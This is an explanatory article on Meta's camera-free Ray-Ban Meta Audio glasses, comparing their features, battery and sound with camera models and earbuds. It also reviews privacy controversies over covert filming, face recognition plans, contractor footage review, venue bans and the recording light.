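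The directions almost certainly work on Ray-Ban Meta Audio, though the reports on version 128 don't confirm it. Gear Live lists the plain Ray-Ban Meta and Oakley Meta frames, but its report was written three weeks before Meta announced the Audio glasses, and Keverenge doesn't mention the model. The Audio glasses have the microphones and speakers the feature needs, and the phone does everything else. The glasses also began shipping after version 128 was widely available, and Meta is unlikely to have left its best camera-free feature off its only model without a camera. If it did, owners can still play directions from a map app over Bluetooth.

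### An errand in Rome

In a hypothetical example, two American tourists in Rome need laundry detergent. One wears Ray-Ban Meta Gen 3, the other wears Ray-Ban Meta Audio, and both pairs have every feature their hardware allows.

Both tourists ask for directions to a supermarket and hear the same turns. Meta hasn't published the list of cities where its glasses without a screen give directions, so Rome may not be on it, but Meta extended walking directions on the Ray-Ban Display to Rome in May 2026. If the request fails, both tourists can use a map app.

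The camera helps when the wearer needs to identify a product from a foreign label. If fabric softener looks like the other bottles on a shelf, a Gen 3 wearer can look at a bottle and ask what it is. The glasses photograph the label, and the assistant replies that "ammorbidente" means softener. An Audio wearer can spell the word out or try reading it aloud, which works if the pronunciation is close enough. Photographing the bottle with a phone is probably quicker.

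Both wearers could ask a shop assistant instead. They would have to hold out a phone so the shop assistant could read the translated question, and they would hear the Italian reply in English. The Audio wearer could also use the phone to photograph the shelf.

The camera saved the tourist perhaps half a minute. It would save more time over a day of reading museum labels, menus and bus timetables, and much more for someone who can't read the labels at all. But this help depends on a connection. With mobile data switched off, the Gen 3 wearer would also have to ask the shop assistant. Live translation could still work for both wearers if they had downloaded Italian.

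### Meta AI or Muse?

Reports disagree about which assistant the Audio glasses run. TechSpot's launch report says they run Muse, Meta's agent for carrying out tasks. Other reports from Connect say Muse will reach the glasses only in the coming months and will work partly from what the wearer sees.

The later date is more likely to be right. Meta's launch announcement for Muse listed the glasses only as "coming soon". Tom's Guide's *I tried Ray-Ban Meta's camera-free AI glasses*, published on 18 October after a week of wear, refers to "Meta's AI assistant". That phrase fits Meta AI better than Muse, though it could mean either. Broderick (2026), in *Meta unveils new AI glasses and major upgrades to muse Assistant*, describes Muse as "increasingly being integrated" across Meta's devices, which suggests the work was still under way.

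The similar names may also have caused the confusion, because a reporter who heard that the new glasses used "Muse Spark", the model behind Meta AI, could easily have shortened it to "Muse". So the Audio glasses most likely launched with Meta AI, probably running on Muse Spark in the US and Canada, and will get Muse later.

If Muse comes to the Audio glasses, it will have to work without a camera. That hardly matters for many of its tasks, such as booking a train or disputing a phone bill. A request like "Order the coffee I bought last month" could work equally well on both kinds of glasses, provided that Muse has access to the earlier order.

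The glasses would need a camera to act on "order more of this." They would also need one for "book a table here," said outside a restaurant, unless the phone's location were precise enough to identify the restaurant. An Audio owner would have to name the product or the restaurant.

Neither the model with a camera nor the one without has a screen for checking an order before approving it, so the wearer would have to trust a spoken summary or look at the phone.

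The gap could widen if Meta carries out its longer-term plans. In its spring 2026 announcement, Meta said it wanted the assistant to help continuously through the day instead of only answering questions. Its example was glasses that recognize what the wearer is eating and log the meal automatically. Without a camera, the Audio glasses could only pick up spoken clues, such as the wearer ordering a sandwich, and their microphones would have to stay on while other people were talking.

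## How well do the camera-free glasses work in use?

Early reviewers liked Ray-Ban Meta Audio and didn't miss the camera. Bell (2026) praised the "solid audio and way better battery life" in *Ray-Ban Meta Audio glasses review*, under the headline "No camera, no problem". Amanda Caswell called dropping the camera "the absolute right call" in Tom's Guide's *I've been testing Ray-Ban Meta Audio glasses for 72 hours*.

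Each trial was by one person and too short to show how the battery ages. Both reviews came out on 13 October 2026, the day the glasses began shipping, so Bell and Caswell must have had pairs before customers did, most likely on loan from Meta. Caswell had worn them for three days. Five days after that review, Tom's Guide published a second piece by Caswell, an opinion article about everyday uses, written after a week of wear. Both of Caswell's pieces open with the same admission that the glasses didn't impress at first, so they almost certainly describe one continuous trial and shouldn't count as two favourable results.

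Caswell's change of mind is mildly encouraging, though, because new gadgets tend to lose their appeal within days. Caswell first thought of the glasses as little more than sunglasses with speakers, but came to like them, partly because they weren't exciting.

Scott Younker's launch-day verdict for Tom's Guide was "Lighter, better looking but expensive". Briefly trying glasses at a launch is enough to judge their weight and looks, but not their battery life.

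### Is the 12-hour battery figure realistic?

Bell's verdict supports Meta's claim that the Audio glasses outlast its camera models, but it doesn't confirm 12 hours, because ten hours would also seem "way better" to someone used to older pairs.

Tests of Gen 2, which has a camera, give a rough idea of what to expect. Android Central's *Ray-Ban Meta (Gen 2) impressions* reports 69% of the battery left after two hours of listening indoors at a lowish volume with voice commands switched off. At that rate, a full charge would last about six and a half hours, compared with the eight Meta advertises.

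Meta based the eight-hour figure on much less listening, with only 51 minutes of audio playback in a mix of tasks that also included ten photos, six one-minute videos and seven minutes of live streaming. Meta rates the Oakley Meta Vanguard, a sports model, at nine hours of typical use and six of continuous audio, which is similar to the HSTN's drop from eight hours to five.

On these three models, the battery lasts 63% to 81% as long in continuous listening as in mixed use. If Meta's 12 hours for the Audio glasses is also a mixed-use figure, the same proportions would give 7.5 to 10 hours of music. If it is a listening figure, as Gangwar reported, the glasses would play music for 12 hours. Even the lowest estimate is longer than Android Central got from Gen 2.

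Owners can check the battery life by playing music for two hours from a full charge. A reading of about 83% would suggest 12 hours in total, and 75% would suggest eight. The estimate will be more useful at the volume they normally use, because sound that is 10 decibels louder takes ten times as much speaker power. The speakers account for only part of the battery drain, but someone who listens on a noisy street will still get less time than someone at a desk.

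In the Gen 2 test, a two-minute call and one minute of video used another 8% of the battery, the same as half an hour of music. The video probably used most of that, so people who film a lot would notice the biggest difference in battery life if they switched to the Audio glasses.

### Sound, and how much of it other people hear

Bell was reviewing a pair of glasses, so "solid" means good for glasses and doesn't imply that they match headphones. That is compatible with Aldea (2026), who answers "Probably not" in *When AI glasses could be a worthy headphones replacement* when considering whether smart glasses in general are as good as headphones.

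Open-ear speakers are inherently worse at bass than earbuds that seal the ear canal. A sealed earbud only has to move the small amount of air trapped in the canal, while a speaker in the arm of a pair of glasses plays into open air, where low notes spread out and fade before they reach the eardrum. Traffic noise also gets in and covers the quieter parts of a song.

As for leakage, Meta warns that people near its glasses may hear the sound faintly in a quiet room or at high volume.

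A rough calculation shows why. Sound from a small source gets about 6 decibels quieter each time the distance doubles. If the speaker is 3 cm from the wearer's ear, a person one metre away hears it about 30 decibels quieter than the wearer does. Music that reaches the wearer at 75 decibels would reach that person at 45, or somewhat less if the speaker points away from them. They could hear it in a quiet room, where the background may be 35 decibels, but not on a street at 70 decibels.

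Sound leakage matters most for calls and private messages. A colleague at the next desk may not mind hearing a faint song, but the wearer may not want them to overhear a few words of a doctor's voicemail.

### Calls and the assistant

Meta says the Audio glasses pick up the wearer's voice on calls more clearly than earbuds do. This is plausible because microphones can sit much farther apart on glasses than on a single earbud, and wider spacing makes it easier to separate the wearer's voice from other sounds. When two microphones are 2 cm apart, a sound from the side reaches the second 0.06 milliseconds after the first, compared with 0.44 milliseconds across the width of a pair of glasses. Earbuds can make up for some of this with better processing, so a side-by-side test on a noisy street is needed to check the claim.

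Tech Edition also had an encouraging experience with the camera model, finding the speakers and five microphones the most reliable part of the glasses.

The same reviewer was much less happy with Meta AI, which struggled with context and kept going back to requests for permission. The Audio glasses most likely run the same assistant, so removing the camera won't have fixed these problems. The move to Muse Spark may have helped in the US and Canada, but owners elsewhere may still get the older model's mistakes.

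In one respect, these mistakes matter more on the Audio glasses than on a camera pair, which can still take photos if the owner ignores a poor assistant. Without the assistant, the Audio glasses are only speakers and microphones, which a buyer can get more cheaply elsewhere.

### Comfort and fit

Younker noticed the lower weight when first trying the glasses on, but a launch event is too short to show whether they start to pinch after a full day.

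Fit depends on the frame. Tech Edition found its cat-eye pair slightly small, but the Audio glasses come only in the Clubmaster and Burbank shapes. Trying on those two is a better guide to fit than reading reviews of other models.

### Doing without the camera

Caswell's second article appeared under the line "Removing the camera actually made Meta's AI glasses more useful". The camera models can do nearly everything the Audio glasses can, and more, but the claim makes sense if people wear the Audio glasses for more of the day and so get more use out of them.

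In TechRadar's *After three weeks wearing the Meta Ray-Ban Scriber Optics*, the reviewer "couldn't be more in love" with the glasses, which have a camera, and called them a favourite piece of technology of 2026 so far. But the reviewer was also "scared to wear them" because smart glasses had become so controversial. Glasses without a camera could suit such an owner much better, even with fewer features.

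The Audio glasses won't be welcome everywhere. TechRadar lists offices, event spaces, pubs and courtrooms among the places that have banned smart glasses. A ban on all smart glasses would cover the Audio glasses, and even where only cameras are banned, a doorman may not know that these glasses don't have one. Anyone who gets them with prescription lenses should probably carry an ordinary pair as well.

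A week is also too short to test whether someone will miss the camera. Most people don't need hands-free video on an ordinary day, but they might want it on holiday, or while holding the saddle as a child learns to ride a bicycle. Bell's and Caswell's experiences are good evidence that the glasses are pleasant to use from day to day without a camera, but an owner might still regret the choice a few times a year, and a blind reviewer might well have regretted it on the first day.

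### Are they better than earbuds?

Earbuds are the better buy for sound alone. Apple's AirPods Pro 3, a popular high-end pair, launched in September 2025 at $249, which is $100 less than the Audio glasses. They seal the ear and cancel outside noise, so they are far better on a plane or a loud train.

Younker called the Audio glasses expensive while Bell called them "a win for everyone", probably because they are expensive compared with earbuds but cheap compared with Meta's new camera glasses. A buyer who was going to pay for Ray-Ban frames anyway can subtract the price of those frames, and the glasses may then cost less than the earbuds.

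The glasses are better than earbuds for people who want to listen for hours, because some people find any earbud uncomfortable after an hour or two. Like the glasses, many earbuds can let the wearer hear traffic and conversation, which they do by playing outside sound from their microphones.

The Audio glasses' battery advantage over earbuds is smaller in use than the ratings suggest. Meta rates the glasses at 12 hours, and Apple rates the AirPods Pro 3 at eight with noise cancelling. But a person can put earbuds in their case over lunch and lose only the music, while someone who needs prescription lenses can't see properly while their glasses are charging. Android Central's reviewer got half a charge into the Gen 2 glasses in 20 minutes, which is quick, but still a long time to go without clear vision. These wearers need the glasses to last all day, and even 12 hours falls short of a 16-hour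 day if they listen throughout.

Dark lenses are also awkward for listening in bed or on an evening walk, so clear lenses or ones that darken in sunlight are a better choice for a buyer who wants to replace earbuds.

Help with hearing is another reason to compare prices. Apple includes a hearing aid feature for mild to moderate hearing loss with its AirPods Pro, in countries where it is approved. Meta charges extra for Hearing Enhancement on the Audio glasses, and limits use of a similar feature, Conversation Focus. HearingTracker, a website about hearing aids, reported in July 2026 that people without a Meta One Premium subscription could use Conversation Focus for only three hours a month, and that subscribers, who paid $19.99 a month, got 15 hours. Fifteen hours might cover a weekly dinner in a noisy restaurant, but not a working week of meetings. For people who want more help from a pair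 of glasses, and can do without music and calls, HearingTracker suggests Nuance Audio, glasses with built-in hearing aids.

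## Why do people object to smart glasses that can record them?

People object mostly because someone wearing camera glasses can film them without their noticing. In 2025 and 2026, some women did not know a man had filmed them this way until the video appeared on social media, often with abusive comments underneath. People also object that Meta has worked on face recognition for its glasses and that its contractors have watched footage from inside people's homes.

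These problems need different remedies. A more noticeable recording light might help a woman realise that a man is filming her in a shop, but it wouldn't stop a contractor from watching the video.

People complained about smart glasses before Ray-Ban Meta glasses existed. Gioino (2026), in *Meta promised it wouldn’t spy on you with its AI smart glasses*, recalls that bars, restaurants and casinos banned Google Glass after Google showed its prototype in 2013, and that people called the wearers "Glassholes". Ray-Ban Meta glasses are harder to recognize than Google Glass, which looked like a gadget, because they look like ordinary Ray-Bans.

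### How glasses differ from a phone

People can easily notice a raised phone and object or turn away, but someone wearing camera glasses can film a whole conversation while chatting and keeping eye contact. Good Law Project, a British campaign group, and most other critics of smart glasses make this argument.

Whether someone knows about the camera may matter in law. Gene Kang, a lawyer interviewed in *People are going to extreme lengths to stop themselves from being filmed* (Hong, 2026), said that someone who sees a raised phone and doesn't object has arguably consented. That argument is much harder to make about someone who never knew of the camera, and Kang thought such a person might have a legal claim. This is one lawyer's opinion, and Kang didn't cite a court case decided this way.

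Smart glasses can record a clear view from eye level, and the person opposite has no reason to find them odd. People can also film secretly with phones, for instance from a shirt pocket, but the angle is poor and a phone in an odd position can look suspicious.

It is also hard to tell whether glasses are recording. In 2014, Phil Clapp, who runs the trade body for British cinemas, justified keeping Google Glass out of cinemas by saying it was "more difficult to detect when they are and are not recording". Constantin (2026), in *Meta smart glasses*, found that the 2014 policy was still on the trade body's website.

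Meta's main answer is the capture LED. In July 2026, Meta said an update would also shut off the Gen 2 camera if someone tampered with the light, according to Fortune (2026).

### Women filmed for pickup videos

The best-documented complaint is about men who approach women in public, try a pickup line and secretly film the response.

In CBS News' *Woman covertly filmed by Meta AI smart glasses raises privacy and consent* (2026), Toluwa Omitowoju says she learned about a covert video of her, filmed with the glasses, from friends and people she hadn't talked to in years. She estimated that it had more than 200,000 views. A man also filmed Kassy Zanjani with smart glasses, and she told The Independent she thought he was "purposefully targeting intoxicated women" to get reactions he could use.

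In October 2025 the University of San Francisco warned its students about a man who was approaching women with "unwanted comments and inappropriate dating questions". He had reportedly filmed them with Meta glasses, and officials believed he was posting the videos on TikTok and Instagram. Mondaq, a legal commentary website, describes this case and adds that the BBC had seen hundreds of similar videos from dozens of male influencers.

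Two days after Meta announced the Audio glasses, Tech Times UK's *'Like He Had Betrayed My Confidence'* (2026) reported that the Paris prosecutor's office was investigating complaints that men had used smart glasses to secretly film women and had made money from the footage.

These are mostly accounts by the women or by journalists, and viewers can't always tell which brand of glasses filmed a video. But the accounts are very similar, and the videos are public.

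The University of Sydney's *Smart glasses pose new harassment risks, new research suggests* (2026) describes how researchers there studied 350 of these videos, which men posted on Instagram between September 2023 and March 2026. In the covert videos filmed from the man's point of view, the researchers classified about 60% of the interactions as potential harassment. Many of the women looked uneasy or tried to get away. Some were at work, at the gym, or at the beach in swimwear.

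Hong applies the 60% figure to all the videos, but the university reports it only for the covert ones. The figure for the full set is probably lower, because the researchers found more serious harassment when the filming seemed more hidden.

The study can't show how common harassment is among owners of smart glasses, because the researchers searched for hashtags and keywords that pickup artists use. They also kept videos that looked staged, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Show How Meta's 'Pervert Glasses' Are Used to Harass Women*, so a few of the women may have been acting. The researchers argued that it is often impossible to tell whether a video is staged, and that staged videos may still make the behaviour seem normal.

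Smart glasses clearly make it easier for a man who harasses someone to turn the encounter into a video. But the link between hidden filming and worse harassment doesn't prove that the glasses make men behave worse, because a man who already plans to harass someone has more reason to hide his camera.

It is harder to say how bystanders in general feel. The Sydney study was based on videos, so it doesn't show what the women in them thought, let alone other bystanders. Clare McGlynn, a law professor who works on abuse of women, expects most women to see smart glasses "as more new tech to be used to violate us". Nearby Glasses, an app that warns people when Meta glasses are close by, has been downloaded more than 100,000 times, though some of those downloads will have been out of curiosity. Ben Egliston, one of the Sydney researchers, told 404 Media he was surprised by how firmly the "pervert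 glasses" label had stuck.

Sales were rising quickly over the same period, so not everyone dislikes the glasses. But buyers are a small minority of the people the glasses might film, so their enthusiasm is weak evidence of what everyone else thinks.

### What happens after a video goes online

A video of a man talking to a woman in a shop may cause her trouble for weeks after she walks away. 404 Media recounts a BBC report about a woman whose phone number appeared with a video of her. Strangers "bombarded" her with calls, and men came to her workplace, repeated lines from the video and demanded her social media details.

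A woman who gives out only her Instagram name can still be easy to find. Milica Stilinovic, another of the Sydney researchers, points out that pickup artists often ask for a social media name because it seems less pushy than asking for a phone number. But while she can block one caller, anyone in the comments who works out her Instagram name may also find her real name and location.

In about 43% of the videos in the Sydney study, the women faced abusive comments, some of which revealed personal details. The men had left comments open on 93.3% of the posts. If the 43% figure covers the whole sample, about 46% of the videos that allowed comments received abusive ones.

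The first-person view may make this worse. A columnist in The Irish Times (2026) wrote that footage from the glasses feels like a video game, in which encounters with other people are levels and likes are rewards. This is only one writer's impression, but it fits videos in which the wearer tries to get a stranger's phone number.

Some men also try to profit directly. A woman told the BBC that a man had secretly filmed her at a London shopping centre and then asked for money to remove the video. According to Bitdefender, a security company, TikTok banned the account for bullying and harassment, and Meta removed copies from its platforms. The BBC identified several more accounts on YouTube, Instagram and Threads that the same man allegedly ran.

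Meta owns Instagram, so it controls both the glasses and one of the main places where these videos appear. Instagram disabled several accounts that had gained millions of followers with footage from Meta glasses, and a spokesperson told Hong that the company takes down harassing content when it finds it. Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, made a similar promise about pickup videos in summer 2026. Almost a month later, 404 Media's reporter still found "pages and pages" of them.

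The Sydney researchers have a plausible explanation for why moderation systems can miss pickup videos. The systems look for obvious violations such as nudity, threats or explicit abuse, but a pickup video can look like an ordinary conversation. The problem is that the woman didn't agree to be filmed, which a moderator usually can't tell from the video.

Removal also comes too late to prevent the harm. UC Today's *UK Pub Chain Clarifies Smart Glasses ‘Ban’ Reports* (2026) quotes a post by Henry Angus, who works in education, that compares it to "mopping the floor while the tap runs".

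People have few ways to protect themselves from being filmed. One theory on social media was that singing Disney songs while being filmed would get the video taken down, because Disney would claim copyright. Kang told Hong that this wouldn't work as a legal strategy, because the singer doesn't own the song, and suggested a privacy claim instead.

### Meta's plans for face recognition

At present, a stranger who films someone usually has to search for the person's name afterwards or hope a commenter knows it. Face recognition could give the wearer the name during the encounter.

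The New York Times reported in February 2026 that Meta was planning a facial recognition feature for its smart glasses, known internally as "Name Tag", and might release it that year. A wearer would look at someone, and Meta AI would identify the person and provide information about them. According to the Times report, as summarized in MacRumors' *Meta Plans 'Name Tag' Facial Recognition for Ray-Ban Smart Glasses* (2026), Mark Zuckerberg wanted the feature to make the assistant more useful and to set Meta's glasses apart from competitors.

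The newspaper had seen an internal memo about how to launch the feature. The memo acknowledged "safety and privacy risks" and proposed releasing the feature during a "dynamic political environment", when "civil society groups that we would expect to attack us" would be busy with other concerns (quoted in FlowingData, 2026).

According to Wareable's *Meta internally testing 'Name Tag' facial recognition for smart glasses*, Meta considered offering Name Tag first at a conference for blind people and then expanding it, but didn't do so. The feature could help blind people by telling them which colleague had just walked into a room. But unless Meta restricted whose faces it would identify, a stalker could also use it to identify a stranger.

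The Independent's *Meta plans to add facial recognition software to its glasses despite security* reports that Meta replied it was still "thinking through the options". Facial recognition was therefore a plan, and this isn't evidence that Ray-Ban Meta glasses can already name strangers. The memo still damaged trust because it showed that Meta expected objections and was looking for a time when fewer people would be free to make them.

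Brian Hall, a privacy lawyer, told Gioino that people can already investigate someone they saw in a bar or a courtroom by searching Facebook and Instagram, but with face recognition this would be instant and take "zero effort". He gave the example of someone sitting in court and identifying the witnesses.

### Contractors who watched wearers' footage

In late February 2026 two Swedish newspapers, Svenska Dagbladet and Göteborgs-Posten, reported that workers in Kenya were reviewing footage from Meta's glasses. Meta paid the workers' employer, Sama, to label images and videos so that Meta's AI could learn to interpret them.

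In Gioino's account of the investigation, one worker said, "We see everything, from living rooms to naked bodies." Others described videos of people using the toilet, undressing or watching pornography, as well as images of bank cards. One worker thought the people in such videos didn't know about the camera, because "if they knew they wouldn't be recording".

Some of the people recorded were not wearing the glasses. In one video, which a stranger on another continent watched, a man put his glasses on a bedside table and left the room, and the glasses recorded his wife as she came in and changed. *Meta's Ray-Bans are being banned from pubs, restaurants, and theatres* (Cluley, 2026) says the man hadn't realised the glasses were still on.

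Straight Arrow News' *You’re not the only one seeing what you record on Meta smart* reports that Meta took two months to answer the newspapers, and then mostly referred them to its terms of use and privacy policy. After publication, a spokesperson said that Meta sometimes uses contractors to review what people share with Meta AI, and filters the data first to protect privacy. The newspapers' sources said this filtering sometimes fails, leaving people identifiable, according to eWeek's *Meta AI Glasses Footage Reviewed by Humans, Including Intimate Moments*.

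Accounts differ on how much choice the wearer has. Gioino writes that the workers saw footage from users who had opted in to sharing data for AI training. The Decoder, a German news site about AI, says that the assistant automatically processes speech, images and sometimes video, that Meta's terms allow it to share this data with third parties, and that users can't switch the processing off. Both accounts may be right if the opt-in covers training and the terms cover everything else. Either way, Meta doesn't ask other people who are recorded, such as the wife in the bedroom, for their consent.

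On 4 March, Gina Bartone and Mateo Canu filed a class action in the US against Meta and Luxottica of America. They accuse the companies of advertising the glasses as "designed for privacy, controlled by you" without disclosing that videos go to Meta's servers and then to human reviewers. Brian Hall was unsure whether Meta was liable, because its terms mention that review "can be automated or manual".

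The suit is mainly about what Meta told its customers. Bystanders have no contract with Meta and may never have seen the advertisement. Hall considered bystanders most at risk, and said that US privacy laws protect wearers instead.

Meta ended its contract with Sama less than two months after the newspapers' report, according to a BBC story summarised in Ars Technica's *Meta cuts contractors who reported seeing Ray-Ban Meta users have sex* (2026). Cluley puts the job losses at 1,108 and says Meta ended the contract because the workers had talked to the press. The timing makes that a reasonable suspicion, but Cluley offers no other evidence for it. He also reports that Meta has moved the work to another provider, so human review has continued.

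### Do the bans cover glasses without a camera?

Courts have the clearest rules. New York's, which took effect on 20 July 2026, cover more than camera glasses, although they are usually described as a ban on those. *Prohibition Against Smart Glasses in Court Facilities* (Barry, 2026) defines smart glasses as eyewear or headwear with a camera, microphone, computer or other technology that lets the user record "video or audio".

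Ray-Ban Meta Audio has microphones and a computer, so it almost certainly falls under that definition. The glasses record spoken requests, which weakens an owner's argument that they only take requests and calls, and a court officer at the door is unlikely to discuss it.

New York's courthouse ban on smart glasses applies to more than 1,200 state and local courts, according to The National Law Review's *AI Glasses Not a Good Look in New York Courthouses* (2026). Federal courts in the state set their own rules. Everyone who enters a court covered by the ban, including lawyers and court employees, must hand over any smart glasses for safekeeping until they leave. This includes smart glasses with prescription lenses, so the court system advises people to bring an ordinary pair.

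*New York State Court System Bans Wearing Smart Glasses in Court Buildings* (Andrus, 2026) calls New York the first state with such a ban and traces the concern to a California trial earlier that year. Members of Zuckerberg's security team had worn smart glasses to court, and Judge Carolyn Kuhl threatened to hold them in contempt if they recorded anything.

Philadelphia's courts had already acted on 30 March, banning eyewear with "video and audio recording capability", again including prescription pairs, to protect witnesses and jurors from intimidation (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Read literally, that phrase requires both kinds of recording, so the ban would not cover the Audio glasses. But the newspaper also says the ban covers all forms of smart eyewear. An owner shouldn't rely on the literal reading, because violators could face arrest and a charge of criminal contempt, according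 to 6abc's *Philadelphia Courts implement ban on smart/META AI eyeglasses* (2026).

In England and Wales, court staff confiscate Meta glasses at the entrance, mainly because the law bans taking pictures in court. Local Government Lawyer's *Users who bring Meta glasses into courts or tribunals will have them* notes that people may still bring in smartphones, which can also record. The ban doesn't apply to glasses that can't take pictures, but staff who identify the glasses by brand would probably confiscate the Audio glasses too.

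Courts have a good reason to exclude smart glasses even if they have no camera. Gioino mentions reports that a man in a UK court used smart glasses to get coaching during his testimony. Someone could do that with only a speaker and a microphone.

Other venues' rules are more varied. The last column below is a judgement based on the reported wording.

| Place | Rule | Does it cover Ray-Ban Meta Audio? |
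|---|---|---|
| UK cinemas | Many operators prohibit or restrict "camera-enabled" glasses | No |
| ATG Theatres, UK | Staff ask audiences to remove Meta glasses during shows | Unclear |
| Soho House, private members' clubs | Existing ban on filming applies to Meta glasses | Probably not |
| UK Comic-Con events run by Monopoly Events | Ban on Meta glasses after complaints of covert filming | Unclear |
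| DEF CON, a hacker conference | Ban on camera-equipped glasses, including prescription pairs | Unclear |
| Wetherspoon, a UK pub chain | No ban on the glasses, but no covert filming | No |

The cinema entry comes from Reuters' *UK cinemas restricting Meta AI and other smart glasses over piracy concerns* (2026). The cinemas' trade body told reporters that it knew of no outright bans by its members. Cluley reports the rules at ATG and Soho House, and UC Today reports those at the other three. Ars Technica's *As demand for Meta AI glasses explodes, it’s harder to avoid creepy* (2026) describes a DEF CON ban on smart glasses that allows "no exceptions", so it could cover pairs without a camera.

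Wetherspoon is in the table because many reports wrongly said it had banned the glasses. Its spokesperson told UC Today that the company treats them like phones and that "our instinct was to say 'turn the cameras off'". This is a sensible rule for a pub, but staff may struggle to enforce it because they would have to tell whether a customer in ordinary-looking glasses is filming.

Constantin adds US school districts, basketball arenas and Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the US immigration agency, to the list of places and organisations with restrictions. Their reasons have little in common, and cinemas are worried about piracy as well as privacy, so the number of bans is a poor measure of how many people object to being filmed. But *More Music Venues Ban Smart Glasses To Protect Fan Privacy* (Houghton, 2026) reports that a growing number of concert venues and festivals are banning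 the glasses for privacy reasons.

Some campaigners want to go much further. In Britain, the teacher Guy Holder started a petition asking the government to ban the sale of smart glasses, and later joined a campaign started by technology founder Liz Hunter (The Irish Times, 2026). In August 2026, a German advocacy group said it had filed a criminal complaint against Meta and other sellers of the glasses, citing privacy laws.

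### Apple's delay

Apple has reportedly postponed its first smart glasses, partly because of privacy concerns. *Apple's Smart Glasses Have a Meta Problem* (Abdullahi, 2026) cites a July 2026 report by Bloomberg's Mark Gurman that Apple had meant to introduce the glasses in late 2026 and sell them from early 2027. The new plan was to show them in June 2027 and start selling them later that year.

Gurman's sources described privacy as "priority No. 1", and said Apple wanted to distance its glasses from the criticism of Meta's. Apple was considering measures such as processing AI requests on the device, uploading no video to the cloud and having no human review. TweakTown also lists prototypes without a camera, which would keep the speakers, microphones and Siri, Apple's voice assistant. Meta announced essentially the same design two months later.

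Privacy may not explain the whole delay. Eyesmart's *Apple Pushes Smart Glasses to Late 2027 as It Wrestles With Privacy* (2026) notes that Gurman had already reported in May that the glasses were delayed for other reasons, and T3's *Apple delays smart glasses over privacy fears, launch expected in 2027* calls privacy only part of the explanation. All these articles rely on Gurman, so they count as one source. Apple also has a commercial motive to emphasize privacy, because it advertises its products as more private than its competitors'.

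### The case for camera glasses

Most people who own camera glasses probably never use them to harass anyone. Meta sold more than seven million pairs in 2025, while the BBC found hundreds of pickup videos by dozens of men. Even a hundred times as many men would be a tiny fraction of owners. But this comparison counts only posted videos. If a man films a woman and keeps the video to himself, neither she nor a researcher is likely to find out.

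The glasses also have many good uses. Dana McKay, a technology researcher quoted in RMIT University's *The dark side of smartglasses and public surveillance*, gives the example of a parent at a child's football match who would rather not look at a phone. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, mentions tattoo artists who film their work with the client's permission. Skiers and climbers might also use the glasses to film what they do.

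Accessibility is a stronger argument, because the camera matters most to blind users, and strict bans can leave them without it. The New York memo lists no exception for disabled people, although other laws may require the courts to make one. Clapp, of the UK cinemas' trade body, told the Kent radio station kmfm that smart glasses can help customers with poor sight or hearing, for instance by showing subtitles, though Ray-Ban Meta glasses have no screen to show them on.

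Filming in public is also often legal, according to EFF, which warns that other people may not like it and that shops and restaurants can refuse to allow it. This is a better defense for someone who films a street festival than for the pickup artists, who also film women in gyms, workplaces and apartment stairwells. Even where filming is legal, harassing someone or publishing a phone number may not be.

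Defenders also point out that phone cameras are everywhere, so anyone who goes out already risks appearing in a stranger's video. The Week's *Smart glasses* compares the seven million pairs that Meta sold with the 240 million iPhones that Apple sold in the same year. According to 404 Media, Meta similarly argues that its glasses are no different from any other camera.

People mostly object to not knowing when a camera is filming, rather than to the number of cameras around them, so that comparison is unconvincing. The English courts' rule is also less inconsistent than it looks, because an usher can see someone hold up a phone in the public gallery but can't easily tell whether a pair of glasses is filming.

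EFF suggests a reasonable compromise, which is to wear the glasses only for the particular purpose you bought them for. This is easy for a skier, who can leave them in the car after skiing, but harder for someone whose only prescription glasses have a camera.

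## How well does the recording light protect bystanders?

The capture LED gives a useful warning to someone who is close to the wearer, indoors, looking at the glasses and aware of what the light means. It is much less effective outdoors, and on Gen 2 it usually stays dark when the glasses take a photo to answer a question. Since July 2026 Meta has made the light harder to disable, but that only helps people who would notice it.

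### When the light comes on

The light on Ray-Ban Stories measured 0.9 mm. For the 2023 model, Meta enlarged it to 2 mm, about five times the area, and made it blink. It also signals livestreams and video calls, according to EssilorLuxottica.

The recording light's patterns differ between generations. Hamburg's data protection authority took apart a 2023 Wayfarer and compared its light with Gen 2's. The marketing news site PPC Land (2026) describes the authority's 53-page report in detail.

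| What the wearer is doing | 2023 model | Gen 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Taking a photo to keep | Bright flash of about a second | Brief blink |
| Recording a video | Alternates between dim and bright | Alternates between off and bright |
| Asking a visual question | Dim glow | No light |

The investigators found Gen 2's video signal somewhat easier to see than the older model's, because the contrast is greater. However, Gen 2 gives bystanders a worse warning than the older model when the wearer asks a visual question.

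Since the 2023 model, a sensor next to the light has checked whether the light is covered. If it is, the glasses won't take photos or videos and will prompt the wearer to clear it. Ray-Ban Stories had no such sensor, according to UploadVR's *Meta Is Improving Its Smart Glasses Privacy LED Tampering Detection*.

### Do people notice it?

Meta advertises "a light you can't miss" and says it tested the brightness to make sure people could see it in daylight, but it gives no results. The Hamburg investigators found the light on both generations essentially invisible outdoors or in direct sunlight. Indoors, it was visible only to people who stood close and looked straight at the frame.

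In *This is the blink-and-you'll-miss-it sign that Meta glasses are recording*, a Tom's Guide reviewer had a better experience and could see the light even in daylight, though less easily when not looking directly at the glasses. But the reviewer knew where the light was and when it would come on, and a stranger wouldn't.

Any small light is hard to see in sunlight. Direct sun is roughly 100,000 lux and a typical office about 500, so the frame around the LED reflects some 200 times as much light in direct sun, and the LED would have to be far brighter to stand out equally well. The LED is also harder to notice from farther away, because someone four metres away receives a sixteenth of the light that reaches someone one metre away.

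A bystander could also notice the camera itself, but it is getting harder to spot. Song (2026), in *Meta launches cheaper smart glasses without Ray-Ban*, noticed that it looked smaller on Meta's June 2026 glasses than on earlier Ray-Ban models. Meta had introduced the smaller camera with the Optics styles that spring.

*Mind the Gap* (Wang, Peng and colleagues, 2026), the largest recent survey on the light, covered 293 potential bystanders and 232 current or potential wearers in China. Only 41.3% of the bystanders and 35.3% of the wearers considered such lights sufficient. About 42% of bystanders said the lights were too small and easy to overlook, and 39% said they disappeared in bright surroundings.

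Wearers rated the light no better than bystanders did, which is striking because wearers have a reason to defend it. But the survey measured opinions based on pictures of glasses and a written explanation of the light. It didn't test whether participants would notice someone secretly recording them. The sample was also highly educated, with more than 80% holding a bachelor's degree.

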